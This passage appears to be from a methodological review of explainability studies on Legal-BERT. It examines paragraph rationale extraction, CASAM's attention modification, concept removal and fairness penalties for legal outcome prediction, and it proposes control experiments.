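The 50 marked cases for Tasks A and B come from *Paragraph-level Rationale Extraction through Regularization* by Chalkidis, Fergadiotis and colleagues (2021). They trained a small version of Legal-BERT to select about 30% of a case's paragraphs and predict the alleged violations from those alone. In the best version, training also rewarded the model if its selection worked better than a random one, and 53.6% of the top-ranked paragraphs matched the expert's, compared with 35.1% for random paragraphs. This gain over chance is clearly larger than the one Santosh and colleagues achieved on the same cases, which suggests that building the selection into the model helps. The comparison is rough, because the models and the sets of articles differ.

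The paragraphs the model left out still gave a micro-F1 of 55.9, compared with 70.5 for the selected ones and 30.8 for a random classifier, so much of the evidence in these cases is evidently repeated or spread out. The expert also noticed that the models treated health problems and medical examinations as support for Article 3, and appeals to higher courts as support for Article 5, even without concrete evidence. A model can therefore reason poorly even when the words it relies on, such as "medical", look far more plausible in a list than commas do.

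Namazov and colleagues asked lawyers to judge the extracted text. They fine-tuned Legal-BERT on a new, balanced dataset, where it reached an F1 of 0.77, and used two methods to extract passages from ten cases. MaRC searches for a compact set of passages that preserves the prediction, while ISR chooses among several attribution methods for each case. A legal expert who saw only the extracted passages decided whether they supported finding a violation and whether they were enough to establish one. MaRC's passages failed both tests in seven cases, and ISR's in nine.

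MaRC did very well on the usual measures of faithfulness. Its normalised sufficiency was 0.61, compared with 0.25 for random passages, and its normalised comprehensiveness was 0.78, compared with 0.45 (higher is better for both). So the passages MaRC selects can strongly affect the model's prediction without giving a lawyer any reason for it.

The paper prints ISR's 25 passages from one case, *Malayevy v. Russia*. All contain a full stop, and 14 contain a paragraph number, as in "the neighbours . 11 . on 5". They offer limited support for Chen and colleagues' observation that punctuation ranks highly, and suggest that many of the full stops mark the start of a numbered paragraph. The support is limited because the case is full of initials and dates, the researchers chose it to illustrate incomprehensible passages, and there is no random selection from the same text for comparison. ISR can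 also use attention weights, which tend to be high for punctuation in BERT models.

Staliūnaitė, Valvoda and Satoh (2024), in *Comparative Study of Explainability Methods for Legal Outcome Prediction*, compared paragraph scores with the paragraphs that the court cites in its reasoning. For each article, their Legal-BERT model predicted whether the court found a violation, rejected the claim or received no claim. They scored the paragraphs with integrated gradients and with a contrastive method designed to find the facts that separate one outcome from another. The scores' rank correlations with the cited paragraphs were very low, between 0.003 and 0.094 in absolute value. A perfect ranking would reach 0.80 if the court cites about 31% of the paragraphs.

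Part of the mismatch may come from the standard. According to the expert in the study by Chalkidis, Fergadiotis and colleagues, the court cites some paragraphs for technical reasons and omits others that support the allegations. We also have little reason to expect a match for articles that the applicant didn't invoke. The model was bad at recognising rejected claims, with an F1 of 17 out of 100, so its scores for that outcome mostly explain wrong predictions.

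Staliūnaitė and colleagues also removed 27 legal concepts, one at a time, from the model's internal vectors. None of the removals had a statistically significant effect on the predictions, so they conclude that the model doesn't depend on these concepts. This evidence is weakened by the fact that, for 12 of the 20 concepts in one of the two sets, the classifier meant to detect the concept had an F1 of zero on the development data before the removal. If the classifier couldn't find a concept, removing what it found shows little about whether the model uses that concept. The test sets also seem to have had only 20 to 30 cases, so even a large drop could fail to reach significance. The largest in the table was from 0.39 to 0.13 in F1 for rejected claims.

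Staliūnaitė and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which legal experts often disagreed about which passages explain an outcome. Even a second lawyer would therefore score well below 100% on these comparisons.

Other courts keep different kinds of records. Rosen and Culotta (2026), in *From Arraignment to Resolution*, studied 2,533 criminal cases from a US city. Their model reads the clerks' notes together with data such as charges and earlier outcomes, and predicts which of 20 events will happen at the next hearing. They used three methods to find out what it relies on:

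- In ablation tests, leaving out the notes lowered micro-F1 from 0.572 to 0.534, while leaving out demographic data lowered it by only 0.003.
- Integrated gradients gave the notes an average score of 111, compared with 42 for the charges.
- In counterfactual tests, changing the number of earlier cases shifted the predicted probabilities by 0.0032 on average, changing the defendant's age by 0.0017 and changing race by 0.0009.

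The first two methods rank the notes as most important. The third tested only individual facts about the defendant, so it can't confirm this. All three score whole parts of the input rather than words, and no lawyer assessed the results. Still, the ablation tests show why it is useful to remove inputs in groups. Leaving out the notes and the previous outcomes together lowered micro-F1 by 0.062, more than the 0.041 total from leaving out each separately. Each seems to partly make up for the loss of the other, like "detained" and "custody" in the toy classifier.

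Rosen and Culotta also read the notes in cases where the model was confident but wrong. In one domestic abuse case, the model gave a stay-away order a probability of 0.995, but the court did not issue one. The clerk had written that the court had no information about the victim. A lawyer could examine Legal-BERT's most confident errors the same way. This may reveal missing facts as well as bad rules.

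### How CASAM changes the attention scores

Chen and colleagues tried to repair Legal-BERT by changing its attention layers. Their method, CASAM, first uses standard software to extract simple statements from the facts, such as "she was entitled to special allowances", and to merge different mentions of the same person or thing. It then builds a matrix A from these statements. The entry for a pair of words is 1 if their combination is supposed to matter for the judgment and 0 otherwise.

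The software recognises a sentence's grammar but not its legal relevance. For example, "The applicant was born in 1984" has a subject and a predicate, so its words could well count as causal, although an applicant's year of birth seldom matters.

CASAM then changes the attention scores S = QKᵀ/√d before the softmax:

S′ = αS + (1 − α)S ⊙ A

Here ⊙ multiplies matching entries, and α is a number between 0 and 1. A pair's score stays the same if its entry in A is 1, and becomes αS, which is closer to zero, if the entry is 0. To block a word, the model would have to give it a very large negative score. A score of zero doesn't block it because the softmax uses e⁰ = 1, so this step doesn't block non-causal information, although Chen and colleagues say it does.

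The next table shows the attention weights for an invented token that attends to only three others.

| Word | Entry in A | Score | Ordinary weight | CASAM, α = 0.5 | CASAM, α = 0 | Actual blocking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| detained | 1 | 2 | 49.5% | 70.5% | 78.7% | 100% |
| the | 0 | 2 | 49.5% | 25.9% | 10.7% | 0% |
| comma | 0 | −2 | 0.9% | 3.5% | 10.7% | 0% |

CASAM lowers the weight of "the" but raises the weight of the comma, because the comma's score is negative and CASAM moves it up towards zero. In long texts, the effect can be much weaker than the table suggests. If α is 0 and "detained" is the only one of 512 tokens with an entry of 1, it gets 1.4% of the attention and the other 511 tokens share the rest.

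The advice on choosing α also seems to be reversed. The paper recommends a higher α if the extraction software is more accurate, but a higher α makes the matrix less important, and α = 1 gives ordinary attention.

### CASAM's gains and its new word list

On Task A, CASAM raised micro-F1 from 72.3 to 73.8 and macro-F1 from 66.0 to 68.5. (The paper's text gives the gains as 3.8% and 4.5%, which doesn't match its table.) Both scores rose by 0.8 points on Task B, and by 0.5 and 1.6 points respectively on LEDGAR.

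These may be real improvements, but the paper doesn't report repeated training runs. In a separate study of Legal-BERT on Task A, El Kacemi and colleagues found that macro-F1 had a standard deviation of 1.3 points across random seeds. If CASAM's runs vary as much, a gap of at least 2.5 points between two single runs would arise by chance about one time in six.

The gains may also come from CASAM's second Legal-BERT encoder, which reads a condensed version of the facts made from the extracted statements and so can fit more of a long case into 512 tokens. The paper's results without the new attention mechanism are identical to plain Legal-BERT's on all three tasks, so this version probably lacks the second encoder too. A fair comparison would keep both encoders and use ordinary attention.

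Masking a function word changed 0.2% of Legal-BERT's predictions on Task A and 0.1% of CASAM's, so there was little to fix. On LEDGAR, the share was 5.2% for Legal-BERT and 3.8% for CASAM, a more meaningful improvement. Chen and colleagues write that CASAM keeps over 99% of its predictions unchanged in all three tasks, but their table shows 89.7% to 99.2% for LEDGAR.

The authors then repeated their count of evidence words. According to the paper, CASAM's list for Task A contains fewer function words and punctuation marks than Legal-BERT's, and more content words. Some function words and punctuation remained, especially on Task B, and the authors attribute this to errors in the extraction software. They take the new list as a sign that the model has learned causal information.

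The list could have changed for a simpler reason. If masking "the" in the full text leaves the condensed version unchanged, the second encoder still has an intact copy of the facts. Masking then has less effect, and "the" falls in the ranking. The paper doesn't explain how masking affects the condensed text.

Content words aren't necessarily legal reasons. The paper's charts include "Ankara" and "Vilnius". Both names indicate the respondent state, one of the clues Santosh and colleagues trained their model to ignore. Without a lawyer's assessment, a list with more content words may only contain more plausible shortcuts.

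### When the explanations change but the predictions stay much the same

El Kacemi and colleagues changed Legal-BERT's training for a different purpose, to make its predictions fairer. They added a penalty based on the stereotype content model, a theory from psychology that people judge social groups by their warmth and competence. The penalty pushes apart the vectors of opposites such as "honest" and "deceptive" or "capable" and "incapable":

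penalty = max(0, cos(h₁, h₂) + 0.5)

Here cos(h₁, h₂) is the cosine similarity of the two words' vectors. A similarity of 0.3 gives a penalty of 0.8, and the penalty is zero only when the similarity is −0.5 or lower.

The next table compares the two kinds of model on Task A, averaged over five random seeds. The fairness gap is the difference in how often the model predicts a violation for two groups of cases, which the researchers separated by searching for keywords. In this study, lower sufficiency is better.

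| Measure | Ordinary Legal-BERT | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Macro-F1 | 0.670 | 0.656 |
| Fairness gap, gender | 0.149 | 0.156 |
| Fairness gap, ethnicity | 0.119 | 0.117 |
| SHAP sufficiency, top 1% | 0.129 | 0.160 |
| SHAP sufficiency, top 5% | 0.128 | 0.170 |
| SHAP sufficiency, top 10% | 0.128 | 0.180 |

Performance and fairness stayed within the variation between seeds, but sufficiency got worse with every seed and at every cutoff. Sufficiency also got worse with integrated gradients, though with much more variation at the 10% cutoff.

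El Kacemi and colleagues then paired the same words at random, so that the pairs no longer expressed opposites. Performance and fairness again hardly changed, and sufficiency at the 5% cutoff rose from 0.123 to 0.162. A penalty on arbitrary word pairs was enough to produce the effect, so the theory of stereotypes can't explain it. In a smaller test with three seeds per model, the effect was about as large in RoBERTa but averaged close to zero in ordinary BERT.

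It isn't entirely clear what got worse. In the ordinary model, keeping ten times as many tokens barely improved sufficiency, from 0.129 to 0.128. In the model with the penalty, keeping more tokens even moved the score further from its original value. Both results would make sense if the measure mostly captured how each model responds to text made up almost entirely of mask markers. The SHAP scores were also rough, because the researchers used only 128 altered copies to score up to 512 tokens. A comparison with random tokens would help show whether the ranking got worse or the response to masking changed, but the paper doesn't include one.

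Either way, the measured explanations changed in a consistent direction, but there was no sign that the model had become fairer. CASAM's new word list could likewise change without the model's legal reasoning improving.

El Kacemi and colleagues also show that a single run can be misleading. The penalty appeared to raise macro-F1 by 1.4 points with their first seed, but it lowered the score by an average of 1.4 points over five seeds.

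### Controls for a retrained model

The random word pairs suggest a control for CASAM. The researcher would shuffle the entries of A, keeping the same number of ones, and retrain the model with both encoders and several seeds. If content words become just as common among the evidence words, the extracted statements aren't the reason for the change.

Santosh and colleagues' method needs a similar control. Suppressing any one of the respondent state, the length of the text or the misleading words improved the match with the experts' paragraphs by a similar amount. All three may have been harmful clues, or almost any discriminator may make the model spread its scores over longer passages. A researcher could test this by replacing Ichim's words with equally common words that have no association with the outcome. If the match improves just as much, the improvement didn't depend on her choice of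 words.

The most direct way to check a repair is to break the shortcut in the test data. For "represented", the researcher would add the standard opening sentence to admissible cases and remove it from inadmissible ones, then count how many predictions change. Far fewer should change after retraining than before. The researcher would also check that the retrained model's predictions still change when a lawyer alters a decisive fact, because a model that ignored the whole text would pass the first test.
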